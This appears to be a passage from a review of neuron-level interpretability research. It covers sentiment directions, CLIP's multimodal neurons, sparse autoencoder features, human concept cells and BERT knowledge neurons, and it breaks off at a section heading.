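Even a single direction doesn't fully describe how models represent sentiment. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, compared positive and negative accounts of the same events, written in different tones and for different readers. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between the positive and negative representations pointed in almost the same direction for every tone and readership. But for an individual pair of texts, this shared direction made up only about 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Some of the remainder varied systematically with tone and intended reader. However, the length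 of a difference doesn't show how much it affects the output.

Studies also agree less on how much models rely on such directions. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, derived directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models. A classifier given only a text's scores on these directions labelled 89% to 91% of tweets correctly. Yet removing the emotion component lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing a random component of matched size. On film reviews the extra loss was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant. These results probably differ from those of Tigges and colleagues partly because Khan and colleagues changed one layer and removed only as much of the emotion component as the size match required, while Tigges and colleagues removed their direction from every layer.

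### Neurons that contribute to the direction

Some of the components that write to the sentiment direction in the residual stream are MLP neurons. Tigges and colleagues compared the output vector of every neuron in GPT-2 small with this direction and found a small number that were much more closely aligned with it than the rest. One of these neurons activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". Another activates on "but" after "not bad", and a third on negative words after contractions such as "didn't". Each seems to adjust the sentiment in a particular kind of phrase rather than record whether a text is positive in general. But these are a few hand-picked examples, and Tigges and colleagues call them anecdotal.

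More recent studies of emotion in language models also work with groups of neurons. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranks the neurons in each layer by how strongly they push the residual stream towards an emotion's direction, then ablates the top ones. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) switched off different proportions of emotion neurons in different ranges of layers and concluded that models process emotion across many layers. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) inserted the activity of neurons associated with one emotion into sentences that expressed another, which made the model predict the inserted emotion more often. This shows that the groups can influence predictions, but not that any single neuron in them represents the emotion.

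A single neuron can still change an individual prediction. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes a case in a RoBERTa model (similar to BERT) fine-tuned to recognise emotions. For a comment praising a horror-film podcast, changing neuron 700 in layer 10 altered the predicted sentiment. Changing neurons 436 and 744 as well cancelled out this effect, so the prediction stayed the same. Someone who had tested only neuron 700 would have concluded that the prediction depended on it. Such disagreements between single-neuron and group tests occurred in only 0.96% of cases.

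## What do the multimodal neurons in CLIP respond to?

The network with the sentiment neuron processed only text. In 2021, OpenAI researchers reported that some neurons in CLIP, an image model, respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of written words. CLIP has an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained together on captioned images from the internet to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match.

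### Finding the neurons

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image side of four CLIP models, mainly RN50-x4. This model is a convolutional network, so its "neurons" are channels, like the units that Bau and colleagues labelled. The study covers the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 channels.

For each neuron, Goh and colleagues looked at the images in a dataset that activated it most, and at the English words that activated it most when shown as images. They also used feature visualisation, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to increase a neuron's activation. This doesn't depend on which images are in a dataset, but when very different images activate the same neuron, the result may be a jumble or show only one of the things the neuron responds to. They therefore steered some visualisations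 towards a theme, such as faces, logos or text. A visualisation steered towards faces shows what kind of face activates the neuron, but not whether the neuron usually responds to faces.

The best-known example is neuron 244, the "Spider-Man neuron". It responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costume, comic-book drawings of the character, real spiders and the written word "spider". A face detector in an older image network did not respond significantly to drawings or text. Goh and colleagues compared neurons like 244 to cells in the human brain that respond to one person in photographs, drawings and written names.

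### People, places and emotions

Other neurons respond to Jesus Christ, Hitler or Lady Gaga. Donald Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model. They suggest that a person is more likely to have a neuron if they appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions. The vast majority of people whom CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and are represented by combinations of neurons. For example, the Trump neuron also fires, more weakly, for his vice-president, Mike Pence, and so helps to represent Pence.

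About 4% of the neurons in RN50-x4 respond to a particular region of the world, or up to 8% on a looser definition. They fire for the region's place names, architecture, clothing and wildlife, and some fire for the right area of an unlabelled world map. The regions that have a neuron vary between models. Every model had an Australia neuron, but some had no UK neuron, and a Europe neuron seemed to respond to the UK instead.

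CLIP can also recognise places for which no dedicated neuron has been found. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a blog post about the study, reports that CLIP could often identify the researchers' own photographs as coming from San Francisco. The researchers found no San Francisco neuron, nor a neat combination of concepts such as "California" and "city". They believed that the information was encoded as a direction or some more complicated structure.

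Dozens of neurons respond to emotions. One, for example, fires for smiles and for words like "joy". English has many more words for emotions than the layer has emotion neurons, so Goh and colleagues worked out which combination of neurons best matches each word. After removing some neurons by hand, they got success plus grumpiness for "jealous" and relaxation plus grumpiness for "bored". For each combination they presented, they then raised the activation of the most important neuron while the network processed a blank image, and the match with the emotion word improved. This is direct evidence that these neurons can change the output, but a test on a blank image shows little about how much they matter in an ordinary photograph.

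### What weaker activations show

To avoid relying on the images that activated the Trump neuron most strongly, Goh and colleagues divided its range of activations into equal intervals and sampled images from each. Someone who could not see the activations then sorted the roughly 650 images into categories. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero had to do with Trump. Weaker activations often came from images of people associated with him.

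This test measures how often a strong activation indicates Trump. It doesn't measure how often pictures of Trump produce a strong activation, so a neuron that fired strongly on only one in ten of them could give the same result. Goh and colleagues point out this limitation, so they also searched the web for pictures of well-known people speaking at a microphone and compared the neuron's activations for each person. The activations were highest for Trump.

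The "East Africa neuron" fits its label less well. Among over 400 images sorted for this neuron, the strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Activations of medium strength, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity.

The Trump neuron also had strongly negative values for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. These values come from before the layer's ReLU, which turns all negative values into zero. The rest of the network therefore can't use this neuron to distinguish these images from others that leave it inactive.

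### Neurons with mixed responses

Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 neurons from this layer themselves. They judged 76% to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and 18% to be polysemantic, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. Neurons seemed to them easier to interpret than random directions, but they did not measure this.

Concepts that share a neuron often have a superficial link. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined". They suggest that the network may have confused the concepts early in training, or may still not distinguish them reliably in some images. Sharing a neuron may also be an efficient way to represent several concepts, in line with the superposition hypothesis. Goh and colleagues did not rule out coincidence.

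The two groups are not clearly separate. Spiders and a comic-book hero have little in common except a name, so one could also call the Spider-Man neuron conjoined. Goh and colleagues compared their neurons to topics, which cover a subject and whatever people associate with it, and did not claim that each neuron responds to only one thing.

### When written words mislead the model

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on something else might make CLIP misclassify it. Goh and colleagues tested this by adding words to 1,000 photographs. Depending on the word, CLIP assigned from about a third to over 90% of the photographs to the target class.

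In one such error, CLIP classified a picture of a dog as a piggy bank after researchers added dollar signs to it. OpenAI attributed this to a "finance neuron", which responds to piggy banks and to written dollar signs. The researchers had found some of the words that cause these errors by inspecting neurons, so the neurons did help them predict errors. But they changed the image, not the neuron, and writing on an image affects many neurons. To isolate the finance neuron's effect, they would have had to add the dollar signs while holding that neuron at its original value.

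*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) provides more direct evidence from a different kind of model, a language model that receives images. It reports that changing multimodal neurons in this model can remove concepts from its captions.

### Tracing a neuron's effect

Ablating a single neuron in CLIP reveals little, because many neurons carry the same information and can make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, instead calculated what each neuron contributes to the output along one route. They used versions of CLIP whose image network is a transformer, mainly the 12-layer ViT-B-32. This network divides an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and computes its output from an extra token called the class token.

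What MLP neurons write directly to the class token hardly varies between images. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore followed what reaches it through attention heads, the parts of later attention layers that copy information between tokens. They call this the neuron's second-order effect:

effect = sum of (pᵢ × aᵢₕ) uₕ over all tokens i and all later heads h

Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at token i, and aᵢₕ is the weight with which head h copies from that token to the class token. Both depend on the image. The vector uₕ is the neuron's output vector multiplied by the matrices of head h and of the output, and it is the same for every image. If the activation at one patch is 2 and a head gives that patch a weight of 0.1, the neuron adds 0.2uₕ to the output through that head.

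To measure how much these effects matter, the researchers replaced them with their averages for all the neurons in a layer at once, then tested accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10. In layer 9, it fell to 29.6%, compared with 52.3% after an ordinary mean ablation of the same neurons, which lets later components compensate.

Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron's effect was important for fewer than 2% of images. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept the effect only on the images where it was largest and replaced it with its average on the rest. When they instead replaced it on the images where it was largest, accuracy dropped significantly.

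Restricting each neuron to a single output direction, with a strength that varied by image, barely reduced accuracy, even though a neuron could push the output in a different direction for each image, depending on which attention heads copy from it. These single directions accounted for only 48.2% of the variance in layer 9, so they seem to capture what matters for classification but not everything the neurons contribute.

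CLIP maps images and captions into one vector space, so a neuron's direction in that space can be described in words. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of the vectors for a limited number of texts. Some of the resulting lists of texts were fairly coherent, such as "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". For neuron 2914, the top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". When they used longer descriptions, the list for this neuron included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The images on which the neuron had the largest effect included both cars and boats.

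Like PRISM, this method can't show how many meanings a neuron has, because the researchers set the number of texts. They needed 128 texts per neuron to get close to the original accuracy, but many of those could be near-synonyms or small corrections.

The unrelated concepts that share a neuron do affect classification. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for words that shared neurons with one class, then generated images that combined the things those words name with an object from another class. When CLIP had to choose between dogs and deer, about 23% of these images misled it, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the figure was between 5% and 8%. The search combined 100 neurons, so the errors can't be attributed to any one of them. The calculation of a neuron's effect also leaves out its influence on other neurons and on which tokens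 later attention heads copy from.

These results are consistent with the 2021 finding that some CLIP neurons respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and writing. Goh and colleagues studied what activates neurons in the last convolutional layer of one kind of network, while Gandelsman and colleagues studied how neurons in a transformer affect the output. Neither group traced the effect of the Spider-Man neuron, which may be more specific to one subject than that of neuron 2914. The 2021 finding doesn't show that CLIP generally represents a subject with one neuron, or that such a neuron affects nothing else.

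### The typical neuron

The Spider-Man and Trump neurons are also poor evidence about neurons in general, because researchers picked them from thousands. For their overview of the layer, Goh and colleagues also chose the kind of visualisation that best illustrated each neuron. Random samples give a fairer picture, especially when there is something to compare them with.

Neurons are usually compared with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction, called an SAE feature, stands for one concept.

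*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 random neurons with 100 features in DINOv3, an image model trained without captions. The features came from a transcoder, a variant of an SAE. For each neuron or feature, an image generator produced four images designed to activate it. GPT-5.4 then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the four images shared a concept. The paper counted scores above 2.5 as a success.

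| | Mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| SAE features | 2.90 | 74% |

This was a small pilot with no human raters. In the main study, which did not include neurons, four people and GPT-5.4 rated images for 100 features on the same scale. The people's averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57, so the success rates might look quite different with another rater. The gap between neurons and features is more informative, since the same model rated both, but Zhou and colleagues designed their image generator for SAE features. They also describe the main study's features as having high activations, and GPT-5.4's average there was also 2.90. If the pilot used the same features, those features may not have been typical.

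The 28% is not comparable with the 76% that Goh and colleagues reported, because they studied a different model and layer and judged each neuron from a range of evidence, not just four generated images.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found a much larger gap in a transformer version of CLIP. They scored each unit or SAE feature by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate it strongly. The best original unit in each layer they tested scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had units, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original units.

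To check the score, they showed people two sets of top images and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score on 79% of 1,000 questions. But the original units were coordinates of the residual stream or of the model's final output, not MLP neurons, so the architecture gives them no privileged basis.

The score also disadvantages such coordinates. It rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a coordinate ranges from −3 to 3, an ordinary image with an activation of 0 is rescaled to 0.5. The score then averages over almost every pair of images in the dataset, so even a perfectly consistent set of top images would hardly raise it. An SAE feature is exactly 0 on most images, so only the images that activate it count toward its score. The low scores show that the coordinates are not selective, but they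 do not show that the top images are unrelated to each other.

SAE features can also change meaning with activation strength, as the East Africa neuron did. Zhou and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the surface and markings of tennis courts at lower activations and to the ball at higher ones. Automated interpretability scores for features may not measure the same thing. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared established interpretability measures for SAE features in image models and found that they correlated neither with one another nor with a score that it had checked against human judgement.

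## What do concept cells in the human brain show about single units?

Concept cells, to which Goh and colleagues compared the Spider-Man neuron, are brain cells that fire for one person, place or thing across very different pictures and even for its name. They are in the medial temporal lobe, a region that is central to memory and includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. A brain cell fires by producing brief electrical pulses called spikes, which researchers usually count to measure its response.

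### How researchers found the cells

Recording a single cell requires an electrode inside the brain, so the evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons implant electrodes for a week or more to find where a patient's seizures start, and the patient can take part in experiments during that time.

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients. In a screening session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each thing that had produced a response, mixed with other pictures. The later recordings helped rule out chance matches.

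Only 343 of the 993 units the electrodes picked up were single cells. The other 650 were "multi-units", groups of nearby cells whose spikes the researchers could not tell apart. A unit counted as responding to a picture if it fired at least two spikes and exceeded its average baseline by more than five standard deviations, and 132 units responded to at least one picture.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested whether a unit responded to a person and not just to one photograph by measuring how well its firing separated pictures of that person from all other pictures. The score is the chance that a random picture of the person produces more firing than a random other picture, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They called a unit invariant if this score was higher than the scores for 99 random sets of pictures. Of the 132 units, 51 were invariant, with a median score of 0.94. Eight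 of the 51 responded to two different people or things, but six of those eight were multi-units, which may have contained two cells that responded to different things.

The best-known unit fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. Its score was 1, but the researchers had counted pictures of her with Brad Pitt, for which the unit did not fire, among the "other" pictures. A unit in a different patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not for other pictures of Catwoman. A third unit fired for pictures of the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and pictures of a Baha'i temple that the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

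Responses to names were much rarer than responses to several pictures. The researchers tested written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 units responded selectively to both pictures of a person and that person's name.

### Spoken names

*Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009) also tested spoken names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013) cites two examples from that study. One cell fired for three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and less strongly for Whoopi Goldberg. Another cell responded in the same way to Saddam Hussein's pictures and name, and to nobody else in the test.

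Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, ran a more thorough test on 450 units in six patients. For each person or thing, they used three pictures, the written name and the spoken name, and presented each of these 30 times. Thirty-five units responded, some to more than one person or thing, which gave 47 cases. The response generalised across pictures in 77% of cases, but only 28% also included responses to both the written and the spoken name. Most of these units therefore don't meet the full definition of a concept cell.

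Each unit responded very similarly to the different pictures that activated it. Only seven of the 35 units had spike counts that let a decoder identify which of these pictures the patient was looking at. We would expect this if the cell represents the person rather than the details of the photograph.

### What a hundred pictures leave out

Each patient saw only a tiny fraction of the things they could recognise. Suppose someone knows 10,000 people, places and things, and a session shows them 100 of these, chosen at random. The table shows how cells with different degrees of selectivity would appear to a researcher.

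| Things the cell fires for | Chance that it fires for at least one of the 100 | Of cells that fire for at least one, share that fire for only one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 95% |
| 50 | 39% | 77% |
| 150 | 78% | 43% |

If a cell that fires for 50 things responds at all in an experiment, it will usually respond to only one of the things tested, and so look like a cell for one thing. If each cell fired for only one thing, researchers would hardly ever see a response. They would expect an average of 0.42 responding cells in a session that recorded 42 cells, but they typically found about eight.

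In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used this kind of reasoning to estimate *a*, the fraction of all things for which a cell fires. If a cell responds to *s* out of *S* pictures, the probability of that result is proportional to *a*^(*s*) (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*). Looking only at the cells that responded would overestimate *a*, so their calculation covered all the cells in a session. They applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions.

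The average estimate was 0.54%, and they concluded that the true value was most likely between 0.2% and 1%. At that average rate, if an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell would fire for roughly 50 to 150 of them. With about a billion neurons in the region, each thing would activate about five million neurons.

These numbers are rough. Counting weaker responses raised the average to 1.2%. The calculation assumes that all cells have the same rate, but a rate of 0.54% predicts about 16 responding units per session, twice as many as there were. Some cells probably fire for far fewer things than others, or for none. Waydo and colleagues consider their estimate an upper bound, partly because electrodes miss cells that stay silent for a whole session and partly because familiar faces may produce more responses than most things. They also mention that the cells might instead signal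 how recent or familiar something is. A cell might then respond to only a few of the hundreds of things that the memory system is tracking at the time.

### Cells that fire for related people

When a concept cell responds to more than one thing, those things are often related. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (2021), the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) tested this more generally, using patients' own ratings of association and a web-based measure, and found that when a cell responded to more than one person or place, they were typically related.

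A cell's firing often doesn't reveal which of several related things the patient is seeing. *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* (2018) reports that most cells with several preferred pictures responded to them in the same way. When Rey and colleagues compared the two kinds of recording in 2020, response strength differed significantly for 14% of picture pairs showing different identities and for 20% of pairs showing the same identity. Response strength therefore distinguished two associated people no better than two photographs of one person. Response timing was slightly more informative.

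Concept cells can form new associations quickly. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, had patients learn pairs of unrelated pictures, one of a person and one of a place. Within a few trials, many cells that had responded to one picture in a pair began to fire for the other as well. A concept cell's responses therefore depend partly on recent experience, and an accurate label for the cell may become incomplete within hours.

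### Does context change the response?

A cell that stands for a person should fire no matter what that person is doing. In rodents and monkeys, cells in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether human cells do the same by placing the same person in two different stories for each of nine patients. In one story, for example, the patient meets the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls and Chan compliments the patient's shirt.

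Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places in the session, and only one of these responded significantly differently between the stories. Patients then retold the stories without seeing the person's picture. None of the 22 units that the researchers could test during this phase differed between stories. A decoder using all the units identified the person 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time (chance is 50%). All the people and places were familiar, so the results might differ for newly met people.

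Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found more influence from context in a larger sample of 3,109 units in 16 patients. Patients saw a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", followed by two pictures to compare. The firing of 597 units depended on the picture, and for 511 of these the question made no significant difference. One unit fired for a biscuit after every question. A separate group responded to the question regardless of the picture, and 50 units responded to particular combinations of question and picture, such as a train after the question about brightness. The strict criterion for an effect may have missed weaker influences of the question. Each thing appeared in only one picture, so some of these cells may not be concept cells.

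Many concept cells seem to respond the same way in different contexts, but not all cells in the medial temporal lobe do. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* that some cells represent particular episodes. Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) report in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* that cells change what they represent between spatial and memory tasks.

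### The dispute over grandmother cells

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical cell that fires only when a person perceives or thinks of their grandmother. The neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin introduced the name in the 1960s, around the time Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed similar "gnostic" cells. Newspapers often presented the Aniston cell as a grandmother cell, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already rejected that reading in their 2005 study. Some units responded to more than one person, and the sessions tested only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. Finding a picture that activated a cell in so short a time also suggested that each cell responded to several.

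In 2009, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended a weaker version of the idea, in which many cells can stand for the same person, and a cell can stand for one person even if it responds somewhat to similar people. David Plaut and James McClelland replied that distributed representations can be sparse too, and that Bowers had not explained what gives such a cell a single meaning. Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman objected that no experiment can show that a cell fires for only one thing, and that the sampling argument makes such a cell unlikely. *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019) criticises Bowers for treating the possibility that grandmother cells exist as evidence that they do.

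Both sides can accept the recordings, since they disagree mostly about how many other things a cell can respond to and still stand for one thing. If a cell fires for 50 of 10,000 things, in line with Waydo and colleagues' estimate, its firing narrows the possibilities to 50, which is very informative but does not identify a person. If two such cells had independent preferences, they would both fire for only about 0.25 of the 10,000 things by chance. A handful of cells could then identify the person, as Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggested. In practice it would take more, because the cells' preferences are related. This is a distributed code, but each cell's firing carries far more information than it would if every cell responded to half of all things.

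### Mixed selectivity elsewhere in the brain

Such selective cells are not typical of the whole brain. Waydo and colleagues cite recordings from one part of the monkey's visual system where the average response rate was about 33%. Cells there and in neighbouring areas also tend to give graded responses that change, for example, with the angle of a face. Neurons in other areas show what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In the rodent parietal cortex, single neurons contribute to several behaviours, and in the monkey prefrontal cortex, many respond to combinations of a task and an object.

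Mixed responses can make decisions easier. Suppose a monkey must press the left button for a face under rule 1 or a house under rule 2, and the right button otherwise. Cell F fires for faces (F = 1) and cell R fires under rule 1 (R = 1). No weighted sum of F and R is higher in both left-button cases than in both right-button cases. But with a mixed cell M that fires only for faces under rule 1, the sum 2M − F − R is 0 whenever the answer is left and −1 whenever it is right, so a later cell can choose the button by adding up its weighted inputs. A neuron that responds to a combination may therefore serve a specific function, and superposition isn't needed to explain it.

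Even in the hippocampus, information about broad categories may be spread over more cells than information about individual people. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) trained models to read picture categories from groups of cells in 24 patients, and found that the category information was distributed over many cells.

### How far the comparison with CLIP goes

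The Halle Berry cell and the Spider-Man neuron are most clearly alike in responding to photographs, drawings and written words. CLIP's image network receives only images, so it can't be tested with spoken names. Both kinds of unit also respond to associated subjects, as the Trump neuron does to Mike Pence.

The concepts that activate a cell in the medial temporal lobe are typically related, whereas some CLIP neurons respond to concepts that share little more than spelling, such as Philadelphia and Philip. CLIP neurons also often activate more strongly the more closely an image relates to the neuron's main subject, while concept cells tend to respond about equally to all their preferred pictures.

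The two systems also have different functions. CLIP's neurons represent whatever helps to match images with captions, and their weights stay fixed after training. Concept cells probably help to form and retrieve memories. A sparse code is useful for this because storing one memory is less likely to disturb another if the two activate mostly different cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a concept cell allows someone to recognise a face, or that a CLIP neuron must play the same role as the cell it resembles.

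The studies of concept cells also don't test what a single cell contributes. None of them switched off one cell to see whether the patient forgot Jennifer Aniston, and if millions of cells respond to her, losing one would probably make no noticeable difference. In announcing the study by Bausch and colleagues, the University of Bonn (2026) describes disrupting the interaction between picture and context cells as a next step. In CLIP, researchers can already record every neuron on millions of images, set any neuron to any value and measure how the output changes.

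## What did the knowledge-neuron experiments find?

The claim that language models hold facts in particular neurons also comes from experiments in which researchers set neurons to chosen values and observed the output. In 2021, a team from Peking University and Microsoft reported that about four neurons in BERT, which they called knowledge neurons, affected how readily it completed a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The knowledge-neuron thesis is the stronger claim that models store facts in small sets of MLP neurons or weights and recall them from there.

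### MLP layers as key-value memories

The thesis grew out of an analogy between MLP layers and key-value memories, which compare a query with a list of keys and return the values that belong to the matching keys. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that an MLP layer has nearly the same form. A neuron's input vector is the key, its output vector is the value, and its activation measures how well the key matches.

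To find out what the keys match, the researchers sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia. For each of these 160 neurons, a graduate student read the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most and noted any pattern that occurred at least three times. Every neuron had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. In the lower nine layers, most patterns were about wording, such as text that ends in "substitutes". In the higher layers, more patterns were about meaning, such as text about television shows.

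These neurons therefore did not each respond to only one thing. One responded both to text ending in the word "press", as in "the player is able to press", and to text about journalism. The study also did not compare neurons with random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found just as many patterns for random directions as for neurons when they tested BERT.

Geva and colleagues then checked whether the values fit the keys. They converted each output vector into a ranking of words and looked at whether the top word was the one that came next in the neuron's top example. It almost never was in layers 1 to 10, but the rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the connection is real, though most neurons did not show it. One neuron that did, in layer 15, promotes the word "part", which was the next word in 92% of its 50 top examples, such as "owing in large".

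On a typical input, 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active. In at least 68% of cases, the word the whole layer promoted most was not the top word of any single neuron. The layer usually adds up hundreds of values, so the analogy doesn't imply that one neuron holds one fact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, still uses the analogy.

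### How Dai and colleagues chose the neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) applied the analogy to facts. They wrote each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). They then gave BERT cloze prompts, which state a fact but leave the object blank for the model to fill in. The prompts came from PARAREL, a dataset in which experts worded each relation in several ways. It supplied 27,738 facts, with about nine prompts each.

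They started from the hypothesis that MLP layers store facts, so they examined only MLP neurons, and only at the position of the blank. This version of BERT has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. For each prompt, they gave every neuron a score based on integrated gradients:

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt

Here a is the neuron's actual activation on the prompt, P(z) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron is held at the value z, and P′ is the slope of P. The formula adds up the slope as the activation rises from zero to a. Dai and colleagues approximated this sum in 20 steps. Using only the slope at a could miss an important neuron if the probability had already levelled off there.

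When only this neuron changes, the integral equals P(a) − P(0). If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.60 with the neuron at its actual value and 0.50 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.10. The score therefore estimates how much setting only that neuron to zero would lower the probability.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. Some of these might respond to the wording and not to the fact. To filter them out, they kept only neurons that passed this threshold for a large share of the fact's prompts. This share started at 70%, and they adjusted it for each relation until its facts had between two and five neurons on average.

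The final average was 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. This number is weak evidence of how many neurons BERT needs for a fact, because the researchers had fixed the range beforehand. The threshold is also relative to the highest score, so a few neurons would pass it for every prompt even if thousands each contributed a tiny amount. The filter assumes that different wordings of a fact rely on the same neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) later found this to be wrong for 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8b.

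### Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

For comparison, Dai and colleagues selected a second set of neurons in the same way but used each neuron's activation as its score. They then set the neurons' activations to zero or doubled them.

| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
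| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in correct answer's probability at zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in correct answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes in probability are relative, so a fall of 29% lowers a probability from 0.60 to about 0.43, and "Dublin" may well remain BERT's top prediction. Dai and colleagues did not report how often the answer changed in this test.

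The fall in probability is also less surprising than it looks, because the researchers had selected neurons whose removal should lower it, and they don't mention testing those neurons on new prompts. Doubling the neurons' activations is a more independent test, since the score used to select them covers only activations between zero and the actual value.

The neurons chosen by activation were a weak baseline because they were highly active on almost any text. Still, the attribution method finds something more specific than general activity, since two facts with different relations share almost no neurons. Facts with the same relation share about 30% of them, so some of the "Ireland, capital, Dublin" neurons may relate to capitals in general.

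*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) later tested knowledge neurons on questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" It identified the neurons from questions about each fact alone, then set them to zero while the model answered the combined question. In Mistral-7B, this made 77% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 9% when the same number of random neurons were set to zero. The figures were 92% and 4% in LLaMA3-8B, and 64% and 26% in LLaMA2-7B.

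Suppressing only the neurons for the first fact still spoiled 32% of Mistral's answers. That fact's answer, General Motors, is not the answer to the whole question, so these neurons do more than promote the final word. Random neurons are a weak comparison, though, because the chosen neurons might matter for answering almost any question.

### Which texts activate the neurons

Dai and colleagues also collected web texts about each fact. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the object, with the object blanked out. The average was 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject, with a random word blanked out, and −0.018 on unrelated texts.

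The two kinds of text also differ in their missing words. In texts that express the fact, the missing word is always a suitable object, such as a city, while in the others it could be anything. A neuron that responds whenever a city name is missing would produce a similar gap.

The examples in the paper are more specific. On "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", the two neurons for that fact had an average activation of 5.77. On a sentence that called Dublin the most iconic destination in Ireland, the average was 1.27. High activation thus seems to require the relation, not just the two names. But this comparison can't distinguish neurons for Ireland's capital from neurons for capitals in general, because both sentences are about Ireland.

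### Changing and erasing facts

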